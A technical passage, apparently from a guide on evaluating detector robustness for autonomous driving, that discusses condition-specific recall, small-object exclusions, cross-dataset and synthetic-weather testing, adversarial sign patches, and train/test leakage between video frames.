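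The average score can also change with the mix of conditions, even when the detector does not. Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night. Its recall is 75% on a test set with equal numbers of day and night pedestrians, but would be 87% on a fleet that encounters 10% of its pedestrians at night. The separate day and night figures apply to the fleet better than the average does, provided the night scenes are reasonably typical of night driving.

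Condition labels can be rougher than they look. For their summary of KITScenes, Schwarzkopf and colleagues calculate the time of day from the height of the sun, which is precise. For weather, they apply an image classifier to one frame from every ten-minute segment, so the labels can miss a short shower. Most of the recordings with unknown weather are night scenes in which the sky isn't visible, so these labels are least useful to someone looking for rain at night. The validation set also over-represents summer recordings and has drier roads than the rest, so using it unchanged would partly test summer driving.

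Other driving datasets share these limitations. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* reviews 78 datasets and finds that unbalanced distributions and inconsistent annotations are recurring problems. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of fast detectors, concludes that no single benchmark covers all driving conditions.

### Objects that are too small to count

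Many benchmarks exclude objects that are too small, too hidden or too uncertain to score. KITTI ignores objects less than 25 pixels high, and its "easy" level requires 40 pixels. It also marks some areas as "don't care", where the annotators didn't label objects individually. Detections in those areas don't affect a detector's score. These rules are sensible for a general benchmark, since the edges of a blurred object can't be located exactly, but they also limit the distance at which the benchmark tests detection.

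The smallest objects that KITTI scores are 25 pixels high. Its camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears that size at roughly 49 metres. At 100 km/h, a car needs about 83 metres to stop if the system reacts within one second and brakes at 7 m/s², so a KITTI score is no evidence that a detector would see this person in time. At 50 km/h, the car stops in about 28 metres, well within the range that KITTI tests.

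*PIV3CAMS* (2024) notes that KITTI annotates only objects in front of the car. KITTI therefore can't show whether a detector works on a side or rear camera.

KITScenes provides a count of the signs that a size rule removes. Schwarzkopf and colleagues tested whether signs stay recognisable in artificially generated street views. As a reference, they ran OWLv2, a detector that searches for objects named in text, on real photographs reduced to 280×498 pixels. They scored only signs that lay fully inside the image and measured at least 8 pixels on their shorter side, which is roughly 50 pixels at the camera's original resolution.

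| Signs | Number | Found by OWLv2 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72,737 | 11,216 | 15.4% |
| Kept by the rule | 8,046 | 5,734 | 71.3% |
| Removed by the rule | 64,691 | 5,482 | 8.5% |

The rule removes 89% of the signs and raises recall from 15% to 71%. Schwarzkopf and colleagues state that their test measures large, fully visible signs rather than distant ones. That is reasonable for comparing generated images, but it would hide most failures in a robustness test. Recall on small signs is low here partly because the photographs were shrunk, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform at full resolution. A robustness report should give the number of excluded objects and, where the labels are good enough, a separate score for them.

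### How few objects remain under a narrow condition

The same 8,046 signs come from about 1.8 hours of KITScenes recordings, sampled as 543 short clips with eight scored frames each. A dataset this size can quickly run out of examples for a specific test, such as how well a detector finds signs at night in rain.

Schwarzkopf and colleagues also took 483 samples from the same group of recordings to test driving models, and 63 of these, or 13%, are in the night category. The true share may be higher, because each sample seems to have only one category, so a junction at night could be counted only as a junction. There is no usable figure for rain at night, so the calculation below assumes that a tenth of the night scenes had rain. It also assumes that each sign appears in four of the scored frames, which are half a second apart.

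| Selection | Signs left |
|---|---|
| All sign images | 72,737 |
| Large enough and fully inside the frame | 8,046 |
| At night (13%) | about 1,050 |
| At night in rain (a tenth of those, assumed) | about 105 |
| Separate signs, at four images each (assumed) | about 26 |

If the detector finds 21 of the 26 signs, its recall is 81%. Even if the signs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 62% to 91%, which is too wide to distinguish a good detector from a mediocre one. There are also too few signs to break the result down by type, because the KITScenes mapping benchmark has 18 sign classes and each would have one or two examples. The current release has no boxes for moving objects, so there are no labeled pedestrians to test on.

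About 400 separate signs would narrow the uncertainty to roughly four points either way. At the same rate, collecting them would take about 28 hours of recordings, more than twice KITScenes's total of 11.8 hours. Choosing to drive on rainy nights would take much less recording than driving at random until there was enough rain.

It is better to decide how many objects are needed before collecting any data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe dataset requirements that specify the countries, weather, lighting and road types to cover, along with a minimum number of unique objects. For a robustness set, that minimum should apply to each condition separately. Otherwise, a dataset could meet a requirement of 10,000 unique pedestrians with 9,950 of them recorded in sunshine, leaving only 50 for all other conditions.

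### Training on one dataset and testing on another

When training and test images come from the same dataset, they usually share cities, cameras and annotation rules, all of which can help a detector without anyone noticing. Testing on a different dataset removes these advantages and needs no new footage. It is also closer to what happens when a manufacturer sells a car in a new country. As with BDD100K and ACDC, though, a low score can have many causes.

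A comparison in *BMD-45* (2026) shows how to set up such a test. The BMD-45 dataset contains vehicle images from fixed traffic cameras in cities of the developing world, and IDD is an Indian dataset recorded from moving cars. The comparison used only the vehicle classes found in both datasets. The table gives the results for D-FINE, a recent detector, as mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

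| Training data | Tested on IDD | Tested on BMD-45 |
|---|---|---|
| IDD | 0.444 | 0.468 |
| BMD-45 | 0.261 | 0.823 |

As with the held-out regions in TS-1M, a fair test of robustness keeps the test images the same and changes the training data. The top row alone can't show that the detector trained on IDD is robust, even though it scores slightly better on BMD-45 than on IDD. The bottom row shows that BMD-45 is much easier for a detector trained on similar images, which scores 0.355 higher there than the IDD detector. On the IDD images, training on BMD-45 instead of IDD lowers the score by 0.183. The two losses are nearly equal as percentages, at 43% and 41%.

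The BMD-45 result still doesn't show which difference between the datasets matters. *BMD-45* attributes the gap to viewpoint, which is plausible because traffic cameras film vehicles from above and dashcams film them from road level. Image quality, traffic density and annotation style could also contribute, as could differences in training quality. After training on BMD-45, YOLOv12-X, the larger version of another detector, reached only 0.341 on that dataset, while the smaller YOLOv12-S reached 0.613. A larger network shouldn't normally do so much worse on the dataset it was trained on, so YOLOv12-X may not have trained properly. This would also distort any estimate of how much its score drops on a new dataset.

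### When the direction of transfer is unclear

In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same detector, Faster R-CNN, separately on Cityscapes, BDD100K and two collections of everyday photographs, COCO and Objects365. They tested each version on all four validation sets, scoring only the classes shared by the training and test datasets. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the detector reached an mAP of 0.402 on Cityscapes and 0.298 on BDD100K. When trained on one of these two datasets and tested on the other, it scored 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the reverse.

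The paper is inconsistent about which dataset was used for training and which for testing. In its results table, the headings show that a detector trained on BDD100K scored 0.275 on Cityscapes. In the text, that score belongs to a detector trained on Cityscapes and tested on BDD100K. The headings are probably right. If they are, a detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs scores 0.206 on Cityscapes, and one trained on Cityscapes scores 0.015 on COCO. The reverse would be strange, since Cityscapes contains only street scenes and eight object classes.

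Even if the headings are right, the asymmetry has at least two possible explanations. BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, so training on it may help a detector handle more varied images. It is also about 24 times as large as Cityscapes. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (Kennerley, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2025) lists 69,852 images from BDD100K and 2,965 from Cityscapes. Training on equally large random samples from each would show how much of the difference comes from size. A fall from 0.298 to 0.025 between two street datasets with nearly the same classes is also steep enough that the label matching should be checked before drawing conclusions from it.

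Chakraborty and colleagues also asked 78 people whether pairs of images came from the same dataset, and 84% of the answers were correct. This fits the idea that each dataset has a recognisable look. But some pairs may have been easy, such as a German street and a kitchen, so we can't infer from this result how well people can distinguish Cityscapes from BDD100K.

### Different names and different boxes

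Datasets divide the same road users into different classes. Kennerley and colleagues compare Waymo, Cityscapes and nuImages, which have 3, 8 and 24 classes respectively. Waymo's "vehicle" class covers five classes in Cityscapes and nine in nuImages. Merging detailed classes into broad ones solves part of the problem, but some classes don't fit within a single class in another dataset. For example, a "police vehicle" in nuImages can be a car or a motorcycle in Cityscapes, so no simple renaming rule works for it.

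Chakraborty and colleagues tried to measure how much naming matters. They used CLIP to replace each predicted class name with the most similar name in the test dataset, if the two were similar enough, and left the boxes unchanged. In the main results, this raised mAP by 0.012 to 0.036 for every pair of different datasets, which suggests that naming explains only a small part of most losses. However, the gain from Objects365 to BDD100K is 0.25 in another table in the paper, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

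Renaming labels can't correct differences in the boxes. Waymo and nuImages put a cyclist and the bicycle in one box, although they label it differently. Cityscapes has one box for the rider and another for the bicycle. Suppose a cyclist crosses in front of the car, and the rider's box measures 60×120 pixels while the box around both rider and bicycle measures 120×160. The smaller box lies inside the larger one, so the IoU is 7,200/19,200, or 0.375. If a detector has learned the Cityscapes rule, a Waymo test with a threshold of 0.5 counts its rider box as a false positive and the cyclist as missed.

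Seen from behind, a bicycle is hardly wider than its rider. If the rider's box is 60×120 and the combined box is 60×160, the IoU is 0.75 and the detection counts. The tester might therefore conclude that the detector has trouble with crossing cyclists, when the misses come only from the difference in how the boxes are drawn. One solution is to join each Cityscapes rider and bicycle into a single box before training. Splitting a combined box is harder because the label doesn't show where the rider ends.

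Kennerley and colleagues provide some evidence that such mismatches affect training too. They combined 3,000 images from each of the three datasets and used a network to translate the labels into the style of the test dataset. On Cityscapes, AP rose from 55.2 with Cityscapes images alone to 59.6. A simpler method, in which a detector trained on Cityscapes labelled the extra images without seeing their original labels, reached 56.9. The 2.7-point difference suggests that carefully translating the original labels is better than discarding them. The experiment doesn't measure how much a mismatch lowers the score when a detector trains on one dataset and runs on another, because every version of the detector had trained on Cityscapes.

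### Using cross-dataset tests for robustness

Before running the detector, a tester can remove some of these confounds by applying one set of rules to the classes and boxes and using training sets of equal size. Clear daytime images from the new dataset are a useful control, as with INTSD.

Sometimes a second dataset isn't necessary. Mahin and colleagues could also have tested their clear-weather detectors on BDD100K's own images of night, rain and snow, which have the same classes and annotation rules as the training images, and compared the results with those on ACDC. A similar drop at night on both datasets would be good evidence that darkness caused it. If the drop were much larger on ACDC, the change of roads, cameras or labels would be the more likely cause.

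## Adding bad weather, camera faults and altered signs

After choosing the footage, a tester needs images of the hard conditions. The tester can record such images on the road, add the conditions to clear images with software, or render whole scenes with computer graphics. These methods differ in where the bounding boxes come from and in how the images can make test results misleading.

| Method | Where the boxes come from | Where realism fails |
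|---|---|---|
| Record | people label the degraded images, sometimes with a clear image of the same place to help | the weather is real, but traffic and camera may change along with it |
| Add effects to clear images | software copies the boxes from the clear image | the effect may not behave like real weather, and a box may mark something nobody can see |
| Render | the software knows where it placed each object | surfaces, light and backgrounds may be too simple |

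### Recording the same street in good and bad weather

ACDC, the bad-weather set in Mahin and colleagues' experiment, includes clear images that could serve as a control. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (*ACDC*, 2021) drove around Switzerland for several days and selected 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 of night. Each recording has only one of these conditions, so the foggy scenes show daylight and no rain. They also recorded each route on a clear day and used GPS to pair each degraded frame with a clear one from nearly the same spot.

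Each pair shows the same road, buildings and signs, but different cars and pedestrians. A tester can therefore compare recall on the same physical sign in fog and in clear weather, but for pedestrians can only compare averages over different people. Sakaridis and colleagues also mounted the camera in front of the windscreen at night and in clear weather, but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the glass may contribute to the drop in those three conditions.

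The 2021 annotations cover only the degraded images and label each pixel with a class, such as "car" or "traffic sign". Testing a detector on the image pairs requires labels that separate individual objects in both images.

Real weather also has to be severe enough to test a detector. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the stretches where the condition was intense, but a tag such as "rainy" doesn't guarantee this. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) trained Faster R-CNN on clear images from BDD100K. It scored 27.8 AP on clear images and 27.6 on rainy ones, probably because many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. On snowy images it scored 23.6. In a separate test, a detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Anyone who uses BDD100K to measure the effect of rain should first check that the images show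 rain falling.

A fog chamber, a space filled with artificial fog, offers more control. The Seeing Through Fog dataset, listed on Ulm University's *Welcome to the DENSE datasets*, has 1,500 measurements from a chamber and 12,000 samples from varied weather and lighting, with hand-drawn bounding boxes. A chamber can hold only a small staged scene, so it can't replace road recordings.

### Adding effects to clean footage

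Software can produce hundreds of degraded versions of a video without another drive. *CURE-TSD*, a sign-detection dataset from the OLIVES Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology, starts with 49 real and 49 rendered videos of 300 frames each. The lab applied 12 effects to the real videos and 11 to the rendered ones, each at five levels. The effects include rain, snow, haze, blur, a dirty lens and codec errors (faults in video compression). *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) did much the same with ten clips of about 4.3 seconds each from two days of driving in Michigan.

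| Dataset | Clean scenes | Versions of each, with the original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE-TSD, real | 49 | 12 × 5 + 1 = 61 | 2,989 videos |
| CURE-TSD, rendered | 49 | 11 × 5 + 1 = 56 | 2,744 videos |
| DRIVE-C | 10 | 12 × 5 + 1 = 61 | 610 clips |

CURE-TSD has about 1.72 million frames in all, but only 98 independent scenes. DRIVE-C's 600 degraded clips show the same ten scenes, which add up to 43 seconds of driving. Only three of them are at night. If one clip contains a cyclist whom the detector always misses, the same miss appears 61 times. The extra versions are useful for measuring how the detector responds as blur or rain gets worse in a given scene, but they add no new streets, signs or people. (They should also stay on the same side of the split as their source, as they do in CURE-TSD.)

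DRIVE-C has no bounding boxes, so it can't yet test a detector. Adding them would take relatively little work, because each degraded frame lines up exactly with its original. A tester could label the 1,280 clean frames and copy the boxes to the 76,800 degraded ones.

The effects in CURE-TSD differ greatly in difficulty. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) reports the average loss in detection performance on the real videos. Shadow reduced performance by about 16%; darkening, noise and blur by between 30% and 48%; rain, snow and haze by at least 48%; and codec errors and exposure faults by more than 80%. An average over all 12 effects would therefore depend heavily on which camera faults the designers included.

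CURE-TSR, a related classification set of about 2.2 million sign crops, applies 12 conditions at five levels. In *From Snow to Rain* (2026), Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues trained a small network on clean crops and found that its accuracy fell to 57.9% under the heaviest rain. Training with AugMix, a general method that randomly alters images, gave a lower accuracy of 29.7%. The best result, 70.2%, came from training with a second network that generated rain. The paper describes these corruptions as natural, but CURE-TSR's rain is computer-generated, so the gain may partly reflect practice on one style of artificial rain. Michaelis and colleagues advise against training on any corruption that appears in the test, because the test should measure how a detector performs on corruptions it hasn't been trained on.

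### Copied boxes and objects that nobody can see

In CURE-TSD, all versions of a video share one annotation file. This is sensible for mild noise, which doesn't move objects, but a codec error can displace whole blocks of the picture, and elastic distortion, one of the standard corruptions, bends the image. Small signs suffer most, since a shift of a couple of pixels can be enough to make a correct detection count as a miss. Part of the 80% loss from codec errors could come from annotation boxes that no longer line up with the signs.

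An effect can also hide an object so completely that people can't find it either. Suppose a test set has 100 signs and heavy synthetic snow makes 30 of them unreadable to people. The detector finds 90 of the 100 in the clean images. In the snow it finds 56 of the 70 readable signs and none of the others. There are three ways to calculate the drop:

| Comparison | Clean recall | Recall in snow | Drop |
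|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 signs both times | 90% | 56% | 34 points |
| All signs when clean, readable signs in snow | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| The same 70 readable signs both times | 68/70 = 97% | 80% | 17 points |

The first comparison counts information missing from the image as a fault of the detector. The second makes the detector look too robust, because the signs that disappear in snow are mostly small or distant ones that were already harder to detect in the clean images. The third is the fairest, because it compares the same signs and leaves out those that people can't read.

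The underlying rule is the title of a 2022 paper on reliability requirements for machine vision, *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. To apply it, a tester can show each degraded image to several people who haven't seen the clean version, ask them to mark the signs, and might then keep a sign if four out of five people find it. People who have seen the clean image know where to look, so their answers would set the limit on degradation too high.

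ACDC's labelling procedure includes a check of what people can read in degraded images. Annotators first labelled each degraded image on its own and left unclear areas blank. They then consulted the matching clear image and the original video, filled in what they could and corrected mistakes. A mask records every pixel whose label changed between the two stages, and so maps what people couldn't read reliably. This is a lenient test of readability, because labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image and a driver has a second or two.

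Unreadable objects still matter for safety, because a car that can't detect a pedestrian in fog should slow down. Test results should therefore include the share of objects that people can't see alongside the recall on those they can. Sakaridis and colleagues also propose a score that rewards a model for reporting low confidence in unreadable areas. A detector can sometimes find objects that people can't see, because a camera may record faint differences that they overlook.

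### Averaging over corruptions

Michaelis and colleagues brought corruption tests to object detection in 2019. They took 15 corruptions that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had designed for classifiers, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, and applied each at five severities to three existing datasets. This gives 75 scores per detector, which they summarise in two numbers. If P(c, s) is the detector's score under corruption c at severity s, then:

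- Mean performance under corruption: mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)
- Relative performance under corruption: rPC = mPC / P(clean)

The robustness drop as a percentage of the clean score is therefore 1 − rPC. The two numbers can rank detectors differently, as in this example with two corruptions and two severities:

| Detector | Clean | Mild fog | Heavy fog | Mild blur | Heavy blur | mPC | rPC |
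|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 55% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 72.5% |

Detector A has the higher mPC because it is much better in mild conditions. Detector B keeps more of its clean score and is slightly better in heavy fog and heavy blur. If the car has to drive in heavy fog, the heavy-fog column is more informative than either average.

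The same reversal occurred in an experiment by Michaelis and colleagues. They trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary COCO photographs and on "stylised" versions, in which software had replaced the textures with those of paintings. Ordinary training gave an mPC of 18.2 and an rPC of 50.2%, while stylised training gave 14.1 and 65.6%. The stylised detector's score fell less mainly because it started lower, at 21.5 on clean images compared with 36.3. Michaelis and colleagues rank detectors by mPC, which seems right, because a useless detector that scored 0.02 on both clean and corrupted images would have a perfect rPC.

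However, mPC gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although only snow, frost and fog directly imitate bad weather. A detector could raise its mPC as much by handling JPEG compression better as by handling snow better. The severity levels also aren't comparable across corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog changes pixel values a lot but leaves local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes only a few pixels and harms detection far more. A report should therefore give the score for each corruption and severity relevant to the car, with mPC as a summary.

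### Whether synthetic weather predicts real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested the connection with segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. They took models trained on Cityscapes, scored them on synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images at severity 3 and on the real bad weather in ACDC, and calculated how closely the two scores were correlated across models. A correlation of 1 would mean that a straight line predicts the real scores perfectly from the synthetic ones, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all.

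| Synthetic condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 corruptions | all of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | night | 0.270 |

With a correlation of 0.349, synthetic fog scores explain only about 12% of the variation in real fog scores (0.349² ≈ 0.12). Agnihotri and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to collect real images of changed conditions. The poor result for night is unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter.

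Synthetic frost, a picture of ice crystals laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. This suggests that some of the correlations between synthetic and real scores don't depend mainly on how closely the synthetic images resemble real weather. A likely explanation is that good models tend to do well on every kind of image, so their synthetic and real scores rise together. Comparing each model's drop from its clean score, instead of the scores themselves, would partly remove this effect.

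Synthetic fog may be a poor predictor of performance in real fog because the standard version adds haze to the whole picture regardless of distance. In real fog, the contrast of an object at distance d shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−βd), where β measures the fog's density. At β = 0.02 per metre, a pedestrian 10 metres away keeps 82% of their contrast, and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. Foggy Cityscapes, a synthetic set that aims for greater realism, uses three such densities. On these, the score of Michaelis and colleagues' Faster R-CNN fell from 36.4 to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7. It remains to be tested whether these scores predict performance in real fog better than scores from the standard effect do.

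Even a good correlation wouldn't reveal the size of the drop. Faster R-CNN's score fell by 17% to 49% in the synthetic fog of Foggy Cityscapes, while in Mahin and colleagues' experiment, YOLO11m's score didn't fall at all in ACDC's real fog. The detectors and datasets differ, but a tester with only the synthetic result could easily have expected a large drop in real fog.

Michaelis and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for detectors. The table compares how detectors trained in three ways performed on synthetic corruptions and on real images from BDD100K. The Cityscapes column shows mPC, and the other two show AP.

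| Training images | Corrupted Cityscapes | Real snow | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 23.6 | 21.5 |
| Stylised | 14.7 | 18.7 | 16.8 |
| Both together | 17.2 | 24.2 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of image gave the best score every time, which supports their view that synthetic and natural robustness are connected. But it raised the score by 41% on the synthetic corruptions and by only 3% in real snow and 5% at night. Stylised training alone did better than ordinary training on corrupted Cityscapes and clearly worse on the real images. The comparison isn't exact, because the detectors in the first column had trained on Cityscapes and the others on BDD100K. The results are still a good reason to confirm any choice between detectors on real images, and to use corruptions mainly for finding weaknesses and measuring how fast performance falls as conditions get worse.

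### Rendering whole scenes

Rendering lets the tester control everything in the picture, including the sun's position and the dirt on a sign. Synset Signset Germany, by Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2024), contains 105,500 rendered sign images, 500 for each of 211 German classes. A network trained on more than 200 worn signs adds scratches, dirt and faded colours. The software places each sign in one of 327 photographed surroundings, often with a tree to cast a shadow, and simulates camera faults such as noise and up to 10 pixels of motion blur. It stores the settings for every image and produces an exact mask of the sign, so nobody has to label the images. The images are crops centred on the sign, so they can only test classification, but the same method would give exact bounding boxes in a full scene.

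Sielemann and colleagues checked the realism of their images by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another, using the 43 classes that GTSRB shares with their dataset. They rendered every image with two programs, Cycles and OGRE. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on GTSRB | Tested on Signset (Cycles) | Tested on Signset (OGRE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 99.9 | 89.4 | 87.4 |
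| Signset (Cycles) | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

Training on rendered signs instead of real ones lowers the score on GTSRB by only 1.6 points, so the images work well as training data. Their value as test data is less clear. The classifier trained on GTSRB misclassifies more than a tenth of the rendered signs, perhaps because they include dirt and blur that GTSRB lacks, or because they look artificial. In the two right-hand columns, changing only the rendering program lowers this classifier's score by 2 points, which gives an idea of how much the artificial look can matter. In a separate experiment with another network, moderate motion blur lowered a robustness measure from 0.90 to 0.88, and an effect of that size could be hard to distinguish from one caused by the renderer.

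The simulation also leaves out retroreflection, which sends headlight beams back towards the car, so a rendered sign at night can't look as it would in headlights. Dirt and wear don't depend on the type of sign, and the simulation includes few objects that could hide a sign. Sielemann and colleagues warn that test data must meet "considerably higher" requirements than training data, because the tester has to relate a score on rendered images to performance on real ones.

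### Simulated patches on real signs

To test detection of deliberately altered signs, researchers have usually either stuck printed patches on a few real signs and photographed them, which is realistic but gives very small samples, or pasted a patch into thousands of digital images without matching the light or the angle. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) combines the two approaches by adding simulated patches to 14,651 real signs in 8,433 street photographs from Mapillary Vistas.

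Each sign has its own instructions for drawing the patch. Software finds reference points on the sign's outline and uses them to tilt and scale the patch to fit. It then matches the patch's contrast and brightness to the sign's. To test how realistic the result was, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of signs with and without a printed patch and compared the photographs with the simulation. The error in the patch's corner positions was 1.72 when the software only moved and resized the patch, and 1.13 when it matched the full perspective.

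The box around the sign stays correct because the patch lies within it. The class labels are less certain. Mapillary Vistas puts all signs in one class, so a classifier proposed a type for each sign, software compared the proposal with the sign's outline, and people inspected the doubtful cases. Comparing outlines can't distinguish one round speed limit sign from another, so labels that confuse them could remain. A simpler version, REAP-S, largely avoids this problem by using only 11 groups based on shape and size.

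Hingun and colleagues also had to assume a physical size for each type of sign. If they assumed 36 inches for a sign that is 24 inches wide, the software would draw a 10-inch patch across 28% of the sign's width instead of 42%, and the test would understate the patch's effect.

The table compares REAP-S with a conventional test, in which software pastes a drawn sign onto a street photograph. It shows the percentage of signs that a patch made the detector miss or misname, counting only signs the detector had found without the patch.

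| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patches, drawn signs | Large patches, real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 | 39.2 | 99.6 | 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 | 38.9 | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 | 28.0 | 96.4 | 83.5 |

Patches were more effective on drawn signs than on real ones in every case, and the results on drawn signs didn't predict which types of sign would be most vulnerable in real images. Lighting was the main reason for the difference, and matching the angle mattered less. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are a smaller threat than people believed. That conclusion is reasonable for the small patch (10×10 inches), but the large ones (two of 10×20 inches) still succeeded on more than 80% of the real signs.

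Hingun and colleagues found that after training on images with patches, DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of those with a small one. They suspect that it had overfitted to the patches. In other robustness tests too, a detector that does better on altered signs than on normal ones has probably learned features of the test rather than of signs.

### From missed frames to missed signs

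A car may still recognise a sign that its detector misses in most frames. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from brands that sell well in the United States, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs with patterns designed to make a detector overlook them. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern, two worked every time and 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% on unfamiliar detectors.

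Wang and colleagues had first tested their copies of the patterns on the original detectors and got success rates similar to or higher than the published ones, so faulty copies don't explain the gap. They suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason. Once one of these systems detects a sign, it stores the sign and its position until the car has passed. To hide a sign, a pattern must therefore work whenever the system could detect the sign.

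Suppose there are 20 such moments and the detector misses the sign 90% of the time, independently at each one. The chance that the car never registers the sign is 0.9^20, or about 12%. But memory increases the effect of false detections. If the detector reports a nonexistent sign 5% of the time, the chance that the car registers it at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A test that counts single frames can therefore greatly overstate the danger of missed signs and understate the danger of false detections.

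These results don't show that commercial systems are robust in general. The patterns came from publicly available detectors and may not have suited the ones in the cars. Wang and colleagues also didn't test false signs on the cars. Memory may help less in bad weather, because a detector that misses a sign in one frame of steady fog will probably miss it in the next. A tester with video should report both recall over single frames and the share of physical signs that the detector finds early enough for the car to react.

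## How neighbouring video frames leak into the test set

The simplest way to divide images between training and test sets is a random frame split, which assigns each image to one set by chance. This works for unrelated photographs, but with video it puts nearly identical frames in both sets, so the test score partly measures how well the detector has memorised its training images.

### Why a random frame split fails

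Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h with a camera that takes 25 images a second, as GTSRB's did. The car moves 56 centimetres between one frame and the next. If a sign 40 metres away is 20 pixels wide in one frame, it is 20.3 pixels wide in the next. The wall behind it, the shadows and the parked van beside it look practically the same. A random frame split then goes wrong in four steps:

1. The split puts frames 11 and 13 of the track in the training set and frame 12 in the test set.
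2. During training, the network adjusts its weights until it draws the right box in frames 11 and 13. It can do this by learning what stop signs look like in general, or by learning that a box belongs just left of this particular brick wall. Both reduce the training error.
3. Frame 12 shows the same sign and the same wall, so either kind of learning produces the right box.
4. On a new street only the general kind helps, but the test score doesn't show how much of it the network has acquired.

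*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a model that learns associations between objects and their backgrounds instead of the objects' own properties. Leakage matters even if the network ignores the background. A faded stop sign half hidden by a branch should be a hard test case, but it becomes easy if the network has trained on 24 other pictures of the same sign.

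A nearest-neighbour classifier shows how much a model could achieve by memory alone, because it gives each new crop the label of the most similar training crop. On GTSRB, where the training and test sets show different physical signs, Stallkamp and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72.8% to 73.8% for this method, depending on how they described the images. With a random frame split, the most similar crop would usually be a neighbouring frame of the same sign, so the method would probably score close to 100% without being any better at reading new signs.

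### The arithmetic for one track

When an 80/20 split assigns each image in a 30-image track independently, the chance that both immediate neighbours of an interior test image are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The chance that at least one is in the training set is therefore 0.96. For the first and last images, which have only one neighbour, it is 0.8. The chance that none of the other 29 images in the track is in the training set is 0.2^29, or about 5 in a billion trillion.

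If images are assigned at random, with 80% going to training, a 30-image track stays entirely in the training set with a probability of 0.8^30, or about 0.12%. If Stallkamp and colleagues had split GTSRB's 1,728 tracks this way, they would have kept about two whole and divided the rest between training and test. A larger test set doesn't help much. Even with a 50/50 split, a test image that isn't at either end of its track has a 75% chance of having at least one immediate neighbour in training.

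Thinning the video before splitting it makes neighbouring frames less alike, but they can still end up on both sides of the split. In the earlier example, a car approaches a stop sign at 10 metres per second and the sign is visible for 60 metres, so it appears in six images at one frame a second. If each image has an 80% chance of going into training, the probability that a test image of the sign has at least one of the other five in training is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%. If the car waits at a red light for a minute, one frame a second still yields 60 nearly identical images.

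Leakage into the validation set can also make the detector worse when training is set to stop once the validation error rises. If the validation frames are near-duplicates of the training frames, memorising helps on both, so the error keeps falling and training continues for too long. *RN-VID* (2020), which presents a method for detecting vehicles in traffic video, used this stopping rule. It reports choosing whole sequences for validation because a random split between frames would probably have led to overfitting on the validation data.

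### GTSRB's track-level split

Stallkamp and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning whole tracks to sets. Within each class, they randomly put about half of the tracks in the training set and a quarter in each of the two test sets, which kept the class proportions the same in all three sets. All 30 images of a sign stayed together, and since GTSRB has only one track per physical sign, no sign appears in more than one set.

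This may also explain why the organisers removed classes with fewer than nine tracks. Nine tracks give about two for each test set, and with fewer, a class's score could depend on a single sign. The organisers also shuffled the test images so that nobody could work out a label from other images of the same track.

They left the training images in their original order, which helps anyone who needs a validation set. The team with the best first-stage program tested various networks on a validation set taken from the training images, and its description of the method doesn't mention tracks. If the team split the images at random, its validation scores were too high and may have favoured networks that memorise well. The 98.98% on the official test set would still be free of this leakage.

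Earlier results on signs are harder to interpret. Stallkamp and colleagues cite a speed limit classifier that scored 92.4% on 1,233 images, but say it is unclear whether images of the same sign were in both the training and test sets. They raise a similar doubt about a score of 95.5% on about 36,000 images of Spanish signs, because the random split preserved only the class proportions. Both figures may be correct, but they are not good evidence of performance on new signs.

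A track-level split suits crops, which show one sign and little else, but not detection in full frames, which can show several tracks at once. If a stop sign belongs to the training set and a speed limit sign 20 metres behind it belongs to the test set, frames that show both will leak whichever set they go in. Splitting by drive avoids this because it keeps all the objects in a frame in the same set. Abbaspour and colleagues pass on the broader advice to separate training and test data in space and time as well as by image features.

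### What TS-1M keeps together

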